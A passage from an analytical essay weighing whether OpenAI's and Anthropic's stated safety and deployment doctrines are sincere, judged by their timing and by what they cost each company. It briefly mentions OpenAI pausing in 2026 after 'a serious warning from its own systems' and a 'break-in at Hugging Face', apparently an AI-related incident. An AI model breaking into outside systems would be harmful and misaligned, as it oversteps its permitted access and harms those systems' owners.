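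Amodei's policies on China are harder to classify. Anthropic supports controls on exporting advanced chips, although it depends on chipmakers that want to export them. It also gives up paying customers by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. But both policies hold back potential competitors. Nvidia has accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture" and told Fortune (2025) that this was not a race to the top, though Nvidia has an interest in selling chips. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hawkish views on China have done harm by obstructing international cooperation.

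Only one of Amodei's nine decisions, the delay in making Mythos-class models generally available, involved holding back a finished model. The rest were mostly safeguards, political positions and refusals to sell to particular customers. Mowshowitz accepts that these had substantial costs but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

### OpenAI: timing and cost

OpenAI changed its mind, and its best evidence, the unexpected misuse of GPT-3, came before it wrote down the doctrine of iterative deployment. The timing therefore gives OpenAI a better claim than Anthropic to have learned from experience.

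But OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 before it had that evidence, and it said openly at the time that selling products would help to fund its work. Lessons from customers therefore can't explain why it started selling access, though they can explain why it continued. OpenAI gave its new account of GPT-2 six years after withholding the model, when its business already depended on frequent releases, which makes Brundage's complaint about rewritten history harder to dismiss.

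The cost test is difficult to apply because following iterative deployment usually makes OpenAI money. The company's sincerity can be tested only when following the doctrine means waiting. OpenAI waited six months before releasing GPT-4, but it did not wait another six months, which might have slowed the race. Leike's complaint suggests that safety researchers also had trouble competing with product teams for computing power.

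OpenAI's record in 2026 is better. Its two pauses and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back, though carrying on after the break-in at Hugging Face would have hurt it too. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop after a serious warning from its own systems, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

### Anthropic: timing and cost

Most of Anthropic's doctrine is older than the first Claude, so it is hard to attribute to revenue. The founders seem to have believed in building frontier models for safety's sake before they had a product to sell.

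Anthropic's later argument is more suspect. In 2022 the company apparently meant to stay just behind the leader. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the race to the top works far better from the frontier, a lesson he said he had "learned repeatedly". The evidence for this is limited, because frontier safety policies began to spread before Anthropic led the field. Altman's pledge on outside evaluators is a better example, but a recent one. This newer belief is also the one that most favours commercial growth, and Anthropic has less evidence for it than for its older claim that safety researchers need strong models.

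Anthropic has made more sacrifices than OpenAI. It gave up an early lead in chatbots, pays for strict filters and challenged the Pentagon. Its record on promises to pause is much weaker. Such a promise requires little sacrifice until the company has to pause, and Anthropic removed its pledge without having paused under it, so nobody will know whether it would have kept the promise. On data retention, it made a decision likely to lose it customers, then reversed it.

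Zarkesh describes a harder test that may come soon. If AI companies agree to slow down together, they will need a shared measure of progress, and any measure will favor some of them. OpenAI's published perplexity figures might be the basis for one, though he admits that OpenAI may expect to benefit. Anthropic will be able to find reasonable objections to almost any proposal, and he doubts that even its own staff could tell these objections apart from the company's wish to stay ahead. If Anthropic accepted a binding limit that left OpenAI in front, it would be very hard to call the race to the top an excuse.
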